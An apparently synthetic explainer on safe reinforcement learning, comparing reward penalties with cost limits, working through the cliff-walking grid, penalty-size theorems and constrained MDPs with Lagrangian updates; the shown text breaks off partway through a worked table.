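# Penalties, constraints and the risk of failure while a reinforcement learning agent explores

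## How a learning agent meets failure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that bring higher numbers. Researchers have trained agents this way to play backgammon and Go, control robots and drive simulated cars. The agent has to make errors to learn, and in the physical world an error can wreck the machine or hurt someone. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning study how a designer should describe failure to the agent, and how the agent should behave before it knows what leads to failure.

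### States, rewards and returns

At every time step, the environment is in some *state*. For a walking robot, the state might include the angle and speed of each joint. The agent picks an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number that may be negative. The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the chances of each next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

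A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode or a lifetime. Designers usually count later rewards for less, multiplying by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each further step:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends. It also makes a penalty count less the later it comes. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 on every step forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 100 now, while a loss of 100 a hundred steps ahead counts as a loss of only about 37.

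The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy. An action value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent that had the action values of the best policy would only need to pick the action with the highest value in each state. A learning agent does not have these values, so it estimates them from experience.

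Many tasks are divided into *episodes*, such as one game or one trip through a maze. After each episode, a *reset* returns the environment to a starting state. Resetting a simulator is easy, but someone has to pick up a real robot that has fallen over and repair one that has broken. Some agents get no resets. If such an agent enters a *trap*, a region with poor reward that it cannot leave, its reward stays poor from then on.

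An agent improves its estimates only for the actions it tries. If it always takes the action that looks best so far, it may settle for the first decent outcome it finds. The simplest remedy is the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. In simulations from *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), some randomness made agents more likely to find the better goal in a small grid with a low-reward goal and a high-reward goal. In a grid with a cliff, more randomness led to more falls, because a random choice is as likely to be a step over the edge as any other step.

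### Failed, and beyond saving

The designer marks certain states as *failure states*, such as a robot on the ground or a car against a wall. The agent must also avoid states from which failure is inevitable, though nothing visible marks them. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h, one metre from the curb. The car has not hit anything yet, but even full braking will not stop it in time. At the same speed a kilometre away, the driver has many ways to stay safe. A car that brakes hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 31 metres to stop from 80 km/h and about 8 metres from 40 km/h. The point of no return therefore depends on speed as well as position.

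A *viable state* is one from which some policy can avoid failure forever. Papers use different names for the other states. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) calls a state "irrecoverable" if it is not itself a failure but every policy eventually fails from it, and *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) uses "unviable". The word "safe" is used even less consistently. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) it covers every state outside the failure set, including those from which failure is inevitable, while *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calls those states unsafe.

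A controller that follows the rule "never enter a failure state" by checking only the next step can reach a state where no action passes the check, as *Safe Value Functions* (2021) points out. The rule has to keep the agent inside the viable set, the states from which it can still avoid failure. This set is smaller than the set of non-failure states, and the designer usually cannot write it down. *Imagining the Near Future* gets around this by assuming that failure follows within a fixed number of steps of entering an irrecoverable state. A planner with a perfect model that looks that far ahead can then avoid both irrecoverable states and failure. The assumption suits a car near a curb better than a slow leak in a fuel tank, where failure may come much later.

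A viable state can still be undesirable. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) describes a toy spaceship with a few numbered states. States 1, 2 and 3 are viable. In state 4, the ship has not yet failed but can no longer avoid failing. From state 3, the ship can avoid failure forever, but it can never return to states 1 and 2. If the reward in state 3 were poor, the ship would be stuck with it without ever failing.

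Unviable states also make failure harder to learn from. The action that made the crash unavoidable may come many steps earlier, but the agent is penalized only when the car crashes. Simple learning rules pass this information back one state at a time, so the state just before the crash gets a low value first, and the state before that gets one on a later visit. The agent may need to fail repeatedly before it assigns low values to all the unviable states. *Viability of Future Actions* notes that a smaller penalty is enough if the designer has a signal that flags unviable states earlier.

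### Two ways to describe a crash

A warehouse robot earns one point for each parcel it delivers and occasionally crashes into a shelf. The designer can add a *penalty* of −100 to the reward for each crash. Or the designer can leave the reward alone, have the environment send aeparate signal, a *cost* of 1 per crash, and set a *limit* d on the expected cost. Suppose d is 0.05 per episode, which allows an average of one crash in twenty episodes, and the robot has two policies to choose from.

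| Policy | Parcels per episode | Crashes per episode | Score with a −100 penalty | Within the limit of 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50 | 0.10 | 40 | No |
| Careful | 38 | 0.01 | 37 | Yes |

The penalty favours the fast policy, but the limit rules it out. Raising the penalty to 200 changes the scores to 30 and 36, so the careful policy wins under both schemes. The switch happens at a penalty of about 133. If the company then awards two points per parcel, the scores become 80 and 74 and the fast policy is ahead again, even though the company's view of crashes hasn't changed. A penalty sets how many parcels offset one crash, while a limit restricts the crash rate directly and leaves that trade-off unspecified.

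Both encodings are common. In *Bipedal Walker*, from Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, a two-legged robot collects a little over 300 points for walking to the far end of the terrain and gets −100 if it falls. A fall also ends the episode. A robot that falls halfway loses the 100 points and also the 150 or so it would have earned by walking on, so its total loss is larger than the penalty in the reward function.

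The driving simulator MetaDrive uses both reward penalties and separate costs. According to its *Reward, Cost, Termination, and Step Information*, a crash into another vehicle in one main environment brings a default reward of −5 and a cost of 1. In the other main environment, where cars follow recorded routes, the default penalty for the same crash is 1, and the reward for arriving is 5 instead of 10. The penalty for driving off the road is 5 in both, so a crash is penalized as much as leaving the road in the first environment and a fifth as much in the second. The default cost is 1 for either event in both environments.

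### The cliff

A well-known example of failure during learning is a grid of four rows and twelve columns with a start (S), a goal (G) and a cliff (C). Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking* adapts it from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook.

```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
S  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  G
```

The agent can move up, down, left or right, and each step gives a reward of −1. Stepping onto the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to S, but the episode ends only when the agent reaches G. Rewards are undiscounted. The shortest route goes up one square, right eleven and down one, for a return of −13, and runs beside the cliff nearly all the way. A route along the top row takes 17 steps. In the standard version, moves are deterministic, so every square off the cliff is viable and every fall results from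 an action the agent chose.

Two classic algorithms learn different routes here. Both keep a table of action values, and after each step both move one entry of the table a little way towards a target. Write r for the reward just received, s′ for the new state and a′ for an action in it. The targets are:

- Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the maximum over all actions a′
- SARSA: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent really takes next

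SARSA's name comes from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. Its target accounts for the agent's own random actions, while Q-learning's does not. Q-learning computes its target as if the agent always takes the best action next, so a square beside the cliff and six steps from the goal ends up with a value of −6. With ε = 0.1, the agent acts at random one time in ten, and each of the four actions gets a quarter of those draws, so the chance of stepping off from a square beside the cliff is 2.5%. At 100 points a fall, that lowers the expected return by about 2.5 points for each such square, or 25 points for the ten squares above the cliff. SARSA learns to go round by the top row because that takes only 4 extra steps.

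*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also explains the contrast by noting that Q-learning evaluates the greedy policy, while SARSA evaluates the exploratory policy the agent is following. In the neuroscience introduction, with ε at 0.3, the Q-learning agent also walked right above the cliff while the SARSA agent stayed farther away.

On the short route along the cliff edge, eleven squares carry the 2.5% risk of a fall: the ten above the cliff, and the start, where a step to the right goes over. An agent taking this route therefore has a 1 − 0.975¹¹, or 24%, chance of falling at least once on a single pass. This calculation ignores harmless random steps, which send the agent back along the edge or up away from it, but they change the result by only a percentage point or two.

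Since an agent that falls starts again from S, it falls on average 0.243/0.757 = 0.32 times before it reaches the goal, which lowers its return by 32 points per episode. Subtracting the 13 steps of the route and a few more for failed attempts and wandering gives an average return a little above −50. The top-row route should average about −22, given its 17 steps, some wandering, and the small risk of falling at the start square. These estimates roughly match the textbook's learning curves, drawn over 500 episodes with the same ε, in which Q-learning stays around −50 and SARSA around −25, both with a good deal of noise.

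The agent that has learned the better policy therefore collects the worse return for as long as it explores. Over 500 episodes, an agent that always walked along the edge would fall about 160 times. The chance of a fall per pass drops from 58% at ε = 0.3 to 2.7% at ε = 0.01, and if the designer lowers ε gradually to zero, both algorithms end up on the short route. Designers also commonly train an agent with random actions and then switch them off to test it, as the neuroscience introduction describes. The Q-learning agent then scores −13 with no falls, so the test result doesn't show the falls in training. Those falls hardly matter in a simulator, but a real robot on a ledge might be destroyed in its first episode.

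SARSA learns to allow for slips near a cliff only after the agent has fallen off it, so its caution does not remove the problem. The table starts with no information about cliffs, and the entry for "down" in a given square changes only after the agent has moved down from that square. A fall from one square teaches the agent nothing about the square next to it.

### Where the positions part

Researchers have drawn several different conclusions from this predicament.

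- One reward is enough, provided that the penalty in it is large enough; *Imagining the Near Future* takes this line and changes the reward function to penalise violations.
- Failure belongs in a separate cost, and the agent should maximise return while expected cost stays at or under a limit, a problem known as a constrained Markov decision process.
- An average can hide a few disastrous episodes, so the designer should limit how often, or how badly, single episodes go wrong.
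- The agent should stay safe throughout training, and not only once it has finished learning; *Learning Barrier Certificates* aims for no violations at all along the way.
- An agent that does not know whether an action is dangerous should ask someone who does, or hold back; in *When to Ask for Help* (2022) the agent learns to avoid irreversible states and calls on a person to step in.

The debate over these approaches involves four questions. The first is mathematical and asks whether a well-chosen fixed penalty always leads to the same policy as a limit. The second is practical, since penalties and limits may push an agent along different paths during training, with different numbers of crashes before it reaches the best policy. The third is whether an agent can learn where the hazards are without meeting them, which is the difficulty SARSA runs into on the grid. If it can't, the fourth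 is how much risk the information is worth, which somebody has to decide.

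## The case for one reward with a large enough penalty

Designers who put failure into the reward can appeal to Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis, the hypothesis that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. On this view, avoiding a crash is a goal like any other, and the designer only has to find the right penalty for a crash.

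In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) base their case on the hypothesis. A designer who adds a separate cost has to write a second signal, which can be as hard to get right as the reward, and then needs an algorithm with a different objective to use it. They would rather put the effort into a better reward function, since every standard learning algorithm can already maximise a reward. They also object that constrained agents often run with generous limits and keep failing. In a later poster, also titled *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) give a limit of 25 as an example, whereas they want the chance of failure to be as low as the environment allows.

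Even if the hypothesis is true, the designer still has to find a large enough penalty. Most people pick a round number, such as −100, and adjust it if the agent misbehaves. Several groups have tried to replace this guesswork with theorems about how large the penalty must be.

### What a penalty is worth

A small grid in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* shows why no penalty is large or small in itself.

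```
.   .   .   +1
.   #   .   −1
S   .   .   .
```

The agent starts at S, and the episode ends when it reaches either exit. The reward is 1 at the good exit and −1 at the bad exit, and # marks a wall. Moves can slip sideways. In Wollowski's *Optimal Policies Value Iteration* (2020), a move goes as planned 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. An agent that runs into the wall or the border stays where it is. Each step also subtracts a small amount from the total reward, typically 0.04.

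Keep the bad exit at −1 and change only the price of a step. Solving the grid without discounting gives a different best policy in each of these ranges:

| Price of a step | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Below 0 (steps earn reward) | Stays away from both exits for ever |
| 0 to 0.022 | Takes no risk at all |
| 0.022 to 0.045 | Goes the long way round from the bottom row, but accepts some risk of slipping when it is next to the bad exit |
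| 0.045 to 0.45 | Takes the short way up, past the bad exit, from the third square of the bottom row |
| 0.45 to 1.65 | Walks into the bad exit on purpose from the bottom right corner |
| Above 1.65 | Also walks into it from the square on its left, two moves from the good exit |

Teachers often describe these ranges as kinds of life. The headings in the University of Waterloo's *Lecture 18 on Markov Decision Process 1* include "painful", "only slightly dreary" and "good". If life is painful enough, the agent takes any exit it can reach.

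Under the risk-free policy, an agent on the square to the left of the bad exit pushes against the wall, because then it can only slip up or down. It may push many times before it slips. With the usual penalty of 0.04 per step, this is not worthwhile, so the best policy is to move straight up despite a 10% chance of slipping into the bad exit. From S, the best policy reaches an exit in 6.7 steps on average, and 1.4% of its trips end at the bad one. The risk-free policy takes 7.7 steps on average.

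A designer who finds a 1.4% risk too high can raise the penalty. A penalty a little over 1.9 is enough to make the risk-free policy best for trips from S, and one a little over 2.6 is enough for every starting square. Both thresholds rise with the deduction per step and change with the reward at the good exit. The best policy depends on the size of the gap in reward between the two exits relative to the deduction per step. With a deduction of 0.022 per step, the gap of 2 equals about 90 steps, and the agent takes every precaution. With a deduction of 1.65, the same gap equals just over one step.

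### When nothing happens by chance

*Safe Value Functions* proves that in a deterministic system, where each action has one possible outcome, some finite penalty is always enough. Any larger penalty leads to the same best behaviour, so a huge penalty does not make that behaviour more cautious.

The proof depends on viable states, those from which the agent can avoid failure for ever. Suppose the agent starts in one and follows the best policy that never fails. It never receives the penalty, so the size of the penalty doesn't affect the value of that policy. From any other state the agent will eventually fail whatever it does, so raising the penalty lowers the value of that state. With a large enough penalty, every unviable state is worth so much less than every viable one that the agent never gains by leaving the viable states. It therefore stays in them and maximises the original reward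 there.

One assumption does a good deal of work here. There has to be a longest time T that an agent can put off failure once it has left the viable set. The following penalty is then sufficient in discrete time, though a smaller one may also do:

penalty > [R(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (r_out − r_in)/γ − V_low] / γᵀ

R is the highest reward per step in unviable states, so the first term is the most that an agent can collect there before it fails. V_low is the value of the worst viable state under the best safe policy. The middle term compares r_out, the highest reward for an action that leaves the viable set, with r_in, the lowest reward for an action that stays inside it. Dividing by γᵀ offsets the discounting of a penalty that comes T steps late. If the agent can still collect rewards after failing, the result holds with a higher threshold.

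In the paper's example, a robot on a shelf gets −1 per unit of time there, +1 per unit of time while it falls, and nothing once it reaches the far end. Without a penalty, a robot at the ledge does better by driving off. Suppose the robot needs five time units to reach the far end, and a reward one time unit away counts for 37% of an immediate one. By the paper's formula for this case, the penalty has to exceed 4.4 for a fall lasting one time unit, about 14 for two and about 295 for five.

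The threshold also depends on how heavily the robot discounts future rewards. If a reward one time unit away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one, the threshold for the one-unit fall rises from 4.4 to 59. A robot that barely discounts future rewards also needs a somewhat larger penalty, close to 6, because it gives full weight to the five points it loses on the way to the far end.

The task reward can also raise the penalty threshold. In the paper's simulation, a satellite had to stay between two heights, and the discount factor was only 0.6. When the only reward was 1 for resting at the target orbit, any penalty above zero was enough. When the satellite was instead rewarded for being near the right height, whatever its speed, the necessary penalty rose to 111, because the reward also went to satellites that were passing that height too fast to be saved. With a different reward, which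 subtracted points for high speed and for using the thruster, the penalty had to reach 136. Designers add reward terms like these because agents learn slowly when rewards are rare, so the penalty needs to be chosen carefully in ordinary tasks.

### The time it takes to fail

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* has a simpler bound, also for deterministic systems. It needs only three facts about the task besides the discount factor: the highest and lowest reward per step, and H, the largest number of steps between an unsafe action and the failure it leads to. An agent that has failed stays in the failure state and receives the penalty again on every later step. The bound is:

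penalty per step > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

The bound is the penalty at which the best case for the unsafe action and the worst case for the safe one have equal returns. In the best case after the unsafe action, the agent receives r_max for H steps and then the penalty on every later step. In the worst case after the safe action, it can still avoid failure forever and receive r_min on every step, for a return of r_min/(1 − γ).

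The table below assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. The last column gives the equivalent single penalty at the moment of failure, which is the repeated penalty divided by 1 − γ.

| Steps to failure, H | Penalty per step must exceed | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 |

An agent that gets the full reward forever has a return of 100. If failure follows within ten steps, a single penalty of about 10 is enough, partly because failing also ends all further reward. If failure can take 500 steps, the penalty has to be about 150 times the best possible return, because discounting leaves less than 1% of the penalty.

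H counts decisions, so it depends on how often the agent acts. If a car needs 2.8 seconds to stop from 80 km/h, a crash that has become unavoidable will happen within 2.8 seconds. At ten decisions a second, H is 28 and the penalty per step only has to exceed 0.33, but at a hundred decisions a second, H is 278 and the penalty has to exceed 15. A designer who speeds up the controller can avoid this increase by moving γ closer to 1, so that the agent still looks the same number of seconds ahead.

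The bound rests on worst-case assumptions throughout, so a smaller penalty often works, but the designer can calculate the bound without knowing which states are viable. The algorithm in the paper updates the penalty during training from the highest and lowest rewards seen so far, and it looks ten steps ahead in all the experiments.

Some tasks involve several kinds of failure, and the designer may want to rank them. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, do this by multiplying the penalty by the same factor at each level of severity. In a deterministic problem, this factor is the maximum number of extra steps the agent will take to get round a bad region. In one example, a truck has to keep out of certain neighbourhoods when it carries hazardous materials. With a reward of −0.1 per step and a factor of 50, the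 penalty for driving through a bad neighbourhood is −5, so the truck will take a detour of 40 steps but not one of 60. The penalty is −250 for the worst kind of neighbourhood and −12,500 for the worst way to end the trip. With a few more levels, the numbers become awkward for a computer to handle alongside −0.1, as the authors acknowledge.

### When accidents can happen to anyone

In a noisy environment, even a careful agent can fail through bad luck, so the size of the penalty does affect how it behaves. Besides following its fast or careful policy, the warehouse robot from the previous section can also stay parked and deliver nothing. The careful policy averages 38 parcels and 0.01 crashes per episode, so parking is best if the penalty is above 3,800. The designer should therefore keep the penalty below that level, unless they want the robot to stop work rather than accept any risk.

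*Safe Value Functions* suggests that its result should carry over to noisy systems if the agent can stay in a set of states from which it can avoid failure whatever the noise. If no such set exists, the paper predicts that penalties will make the learned policy worse at its task. It also concludes that penalties are a poor tool when the designer is willing to allow some risk.

To deal with noise, Nangue Tasse and colleagues change the aim. They call a policy safe if it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state from every starting state. They consider only tasks in which every episode must end, in either a safe or an unsafe state, so the agent can't avoid failure by staying put forever. Their definition puts safety strictly first, so a policy with a 1.0% chance of failure is better than one with a 1.1% chance, however much longer it takes to complete the task.

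Their "Minmax penalty" is the reward that the agent should get on entering an unsafe state:

min{R_MIN, (R_MIN − R_MAX) · D/C}

R_MIN and R_MAX are the lowest and highest rewards in the task. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time to the end of an episode over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish. C, the controllability, measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. For any two different policies, there is a state where their chances of ending safely differ most, and C is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies.

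The formula compares the reward an agent could gain by being less safe with the extra risk of failure. A less safe policy can gain at most R_MAX − R_MIN on each of about D steps, but in some state it raises the chance of failure by at least C. If the penalty times C is larger than the total possible gain, the less safe policy cannot be optimal.

The paper's main example has four states. From the start, action 1 leads towards the goal with probability 1 − p and into the unsafe state with probability p. Action 2 reverses these probabilities. An agent that avoids the unsafe state arrives at a waiting state, where it reaches the goal with probability 1 − p on each step and otherwise stays put. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the episode ends. With p = 0, the safe route takes two steps, for a total reward of −2. If entering the unsafe state also gives −1, failing at once earns a higher total,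 so the agent chooses to fail. The reward for failing has to be below −2 to prevent this.

In this example, D is 2 for p up to 0.5, and the paper gives C as 1 − 2p for p below 0.5. The Minmax penalty is then −2/(1 − 2p), which is −4 at p = 0.25 and −10 at p = 0.4. At p = 0.5 the two actions have identical effects, so C is zero and no penalty can make the agent safer.

### Does the formula give the smallest penalty?

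According to the theorem in the 2023 paper, any penalty larger than the Minmax penalty makes the optimal policy safe, and any smaller one makes it unsafe.

The claim about smaller penalties is wrong. A room with two doors, each one step away and with no randomness, is a counterexample. Task rewards range from 0 to 1, and the safe door gives a reward of 1. D and C are both 1, so the formula gives −1. But the agent still takes the safe door if the unsafe one gives −0.5, or even +0.5, because the safe door's reward is higher.

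The four-state example is also a counterexample. At the start, the agent's action decides only how likely it is to land in the unsafe state or the waiting state. It prefers the waiting state whenever failing brings less than the expected total for the rest of the safe route, −1 − 1/(1 − p). This total is −2.33 at p = 0.25, where the formula gives −4, and −2.67 at p = 0.4, where the formula gives −10. A penalty of 3 would be enough in both cases. The paper's plots are consistent with this. Leaving D out of the formula makes the penalty smaller, yet the optimal policies were still safe for p close to one half.

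The claim is also false on the more generous reading that a smaller penalty fails for at least one task with rewards in the same range. At p = 0.25, the hardest set of rewards between −1 and 0 needs a penalty of 2.83, well below 4.

The definition of C causes a different problem when two different policies are equally safe. The difference between them is zero, so C is zero and the formula divides by zero. This is common. For example, in a grid with two clear routes to the goal and no slipping, the agent arrives safely by either route. The paper gives C as 1 for deterministic tasks, which overlooks such cases. Even the four-state example has policies that differ only in the waiting state, where both actions do the same thing, though the authors treat these as one policy.

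The guarantee for larger penalties still holds if C is redefined as the smallest difference in safety among pairs of policies that do differ in safety. This C is always above zero, and the argument still works because an unsafe policy always differs from a safe one somewhere. However, the revised formula can give a penalty far larger than necessary. A large environment has an enormous number of policies, and two of them may differ in safety by a tiny fraction of a percent. D depends on the slowest policy that is sure to finish, even if it takes pointless detours.

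Nangue Tasse and colleagues have since changed the claim. On their 2024 poster, they still define the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that leads to safe optimal policies, but D and C now give only a lower and an upper bound for it. The poster also includes a theorem that estimating the exact value is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. This fits the four-state example, where the old formula was too large by a factor of nearly four at p = 0.4.

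### Letting the agent set its own penalty

Working out D and C directly would mean evaluating every policy from every state, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues estimate the penalty from numbers that most learning agents already have. The lowest and highest values a state could have are roughly R_MIN times D and R_MAX times D. The agent therefore tracks the lowest and highest state values it has estimated so far, V_MIN and V_MAX, along with the lowest reward it has received. Whenever it enters an unsafe state, it replaces the reward with V_MIN − V_MAX or the lowest reward received, whichever is lower, and then learns from the step as usual.

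An agent whose estimates have ranged from −1 to 1 would thus give itself −2 for a failure. If the designer doubles all the task rewards, the estimates and the penalty double too, which removes the problem of scale that the 4 by 3 grid illustrates. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) turns this shortcut into its main proposal. The shortcut works with any base algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

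The shortcut leaves out C because, according to the 2023 paper, each accidental failure in a noisy environment lowers the value estimates, so the penalty grows without anyone having to measure the noise. A small calculation supports this up to a point. Suppose the best state is worth 1, and from the worst state the agent fails half the time and otherwise gets nothing, so the worst state is worth half the penalty. The rule then settles at a penalty of −2, because half of −2, minus 1, is −2 again.

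The same rule behaves differently in a state where failure is certain, such as the car one metre from the curb. If the next step is always a failure, the value of the state comes to equal the penalty. The rule then subtracts another 1, the value estimate catches up, and the rule subtracts 1 again. The penalty keeps growing as long as the agent keeps visiting such states, and it never shrinks, because V_MIN is the lowest value seen so far. In a deterministic task this does not harm the best policy, but it can slow training. The paper warns that too large a penalty has this effect, which is why it looks for the smallest one.

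### The best policy and the way to it

The size bounds all concern the policy that is best after learning, and they don't limit how often the agent fails before then. In the cliff grid from the previous section, the short route along the edge is best whether the penalty is zero, 100 or a million, and Q-learning finds it in every case. Because Q-learning's value estimates don't account for its random moves, a larger penalty doesn't move the agent away from the edge, and it keeps falling just as often while it explores.

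*Safe Value Functions* studies the optimal controller and explicitly leaves safe learning aside. It also assumes exact values. An agent with a neural network does not store each state's value separately, so a very low estimate for an unviable state can also lower the estimates for viable states nearby. The paper leaves open whether a finite penalty is still enough for such an agent.

*Imagining the Near Future* addresses the learning period with a second theorem. It assumes the agent has a model that predicts a set of possible next states, and that this set always contains the true one. The agent judges each action by the worst state in the set. If at least one action still has a value of r_min/(1 − γ) or more, the minimum a safe agent can count on, then the action the agent picks is safe. An agent with such a model could avoid a hazard it had never met. But in situations far from any the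 agent has seen, the set would have to be very wide to guarantee that it contained the true next state, and then perhaps no action would reach the required value.

The implemented algorithm is less cautious than the one in the theorem. It averages over the predictions of several learned models, because using the worst-case prediction worked less well, probably by discouraging exploration. It also gathers its first data by acting at random.

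## The case for a separate cost with a limit

To choose a penalty, a designer has to decide what a crash is worth in parcels, trips or whatever else the agent earns. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, argued that it is easier to say how many crashes are acceptable. They thought safety should be specified separately from the task, and that a limit on a separate cost is the natural way to do it. They proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to set up safe exploration, but didn't endorse any particular algorithm.

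OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the paper and its simulated robot tasks, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Like the warehouse robot's penalty, a fixed fine stops deterring collisions if the pay per trip rises enough. With a limit, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

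Ray and colleagues see two problems with a fixed penalty. First, a designer can't work out before training what crash rate a given penalty will produce. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) had already encountered this problem in *Constrained Policy Optimization* with a simulated four-legged robot. The robot earned reward for running in a wide circle, but the safe region was narrower than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, it incurred huge costs, and with a weight of 5, it kept costs down but never learned to earn any reward. Second, as on the cliff grid, even the right penalty doesn't prevent failures while the agent learns.

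They also argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which fewer accidents no longer make the system usefully safer. A limit marks that point. With a penalty of 200, the warehouse robot would still give up as many as two parcels per episode to get from 0.01 crashes per episode to none, even if its owner is content with 0.05. But a limit gives no credit for avoiding crashes below 0.05, so the robot would have no incentive to go from 0.05 crashes to 0.01, even if it could do so by delivering only a tenth of a parcel less.

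Critics, including Nangue Tasse and colleagues, object that the designer now has two functions to get wrong. Ray and colleagues answer that people can teach an agent a cost function by the same methods as a reward function, and they conjecture that costs may carry over better between jobs. A rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another. Both camps cite the reward hypothesis, but it only concerns what numbers can express, not whether the size of a penalty or an acceptable failure rate is easier to choose. That probably depends on the hazard. A company may well have a target for damaged shelves per month, but it is less likely to have one for a kind of accident that nobody has seen yet.

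### The problem in symbols

With a cost c and a limit d, the agent in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has to solve:

maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

J(π) is the expected return of policy π, and J_C(π) is its expected cost. The sums run over time steps t, and E is the average over the randomness in the environment and the policy. A policy is *feasible* if it meets the limit. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit.

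The discount factor affects what the limit d restricts. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 200 adds only 0.13 to the discounted cost, so limiting that cost is different from limiting the number of crashes. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues do not discount the cost and limit the average number of unsafe steps per episode.

Much of the theory also assumes that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit. This is Slater's condition, and the margin is called the Slater gap. In the warehouse, the careful policy has 0.01 crashes against a limit of 0.05, so the gap is 0.04. No policy can have fewer than zero crashes, so a limit of zero fails the condition and these theorems don't apply to it.

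### Occupancy measures

In an ordinary decision process, the agent can work backwards from the last step and pick the best action in each state. This fails in a CMDP, because whether a short cut is worth its risk depends on how much risk the agent runs elsewhere. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, set out the standard way round this, which is to describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*:

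q_h(s, a) = the probability that the agent is in state s at step h and takes action a there

Suppose the warehouse robot enters a narrow aisle on 60% of its trips and speeds up in the aisle half the time. The occupancy of "narrow aisle, speed up" is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If speeding up there causes a crash one time in ten, it adds 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 to the expected number of crashes. In terms of the policy, this figure is a product of two choices the robot makes, so doubling both would quadruple it. In terms of the occupancy, it is just 0.1 times q. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of occupancies, and that makes the whole problem a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly:

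maximise Σ q_h(s, a) r_h(s, a)

subject to:

- Σ q_h(s, a) c_h(s, a) ≤ d
- Σₐ q_h(s, a) = Σ p(s | s′, a′) q_{h−1}(s′, a′), for every state s and every step after the first
- Σₐ q₁(s, a) = the probability of starting in s
- q_h(s, a) ≥ 0

The second condition requires the chance of being in a state to equal the total chance of arriving there from the step before. Once the software has found q, it gets the policy by dividing the chance of being in a state and taking an action by the chance of being in that state. The robot speeds up in the narrow aisle with probability 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. As this example suggests, the best policy may have to choose at random.

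The programme needs one variable for each combination of step, state and action, so a task with 1,000 states, 5 actions and 100 steps needs half a million variables. The state of the four-legged robot consists of 32 continuous numbers, so nobody can list its states.

The programme also needs the transition probabilities and costs, which a learning agent doesn't have. Efroni and colleagues let the agent estimate them and then plan with the lowest costs consistent with its data. The agent therefore treats an action it has hardly tried as nearly safe, and tries it. This optimism keeps the truly best policy among the candidates, but the agent learns about hazards by encountering them.

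### A penalty that adjusts itself

Every linear programme has a companion programme, the dual, whose variables act as prices on the conditions. Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, showed that for CMDPs the two have the same best value under suitable conditions. The price on the limit is the multiplier λ, and it appears in the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

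Imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ ≥ 0 to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can raise λ forever and L has no floor. If the policy meets the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0 when there is slack, and L equals the return. The policy with the best worst case is therefore the best feasible policy. The Lagrangian method looks for it by repeating three steps:

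1. Run the current policy and estimate its return and cost.
2. Improve the policy with an ordinary learning algorithm, using r − λc as the reward. For a neural network with parameters θ, this means θ ← θ + α(∇J − λ∇J_C), where α is the step size and ∇ marks the direction of steepest increase.
3. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is its learning rate.

In step 2 the multiplier λ is a penalty. Unlike a fixed penalty, it changes in step 3, rising when cost is over the limit and falling when cost is below it.

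The table shows three updates for the warehouse robot, with d = 0.05, η = 400 and λ starting at 100. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the robot switches immediately to whichever of its two policies has the higher score.

| Update | λ | Score of fast policy | Score of careful policy | Policy used | Crashes minus limit | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 − 10 = 40 | 38 − 1 = 37 | Fast | +0.05 | 120 |
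| 2 | 120 | 50 − 12 = 38 | 38 − 1.2 = 36.8 | Fast | +0.05 | 140 |
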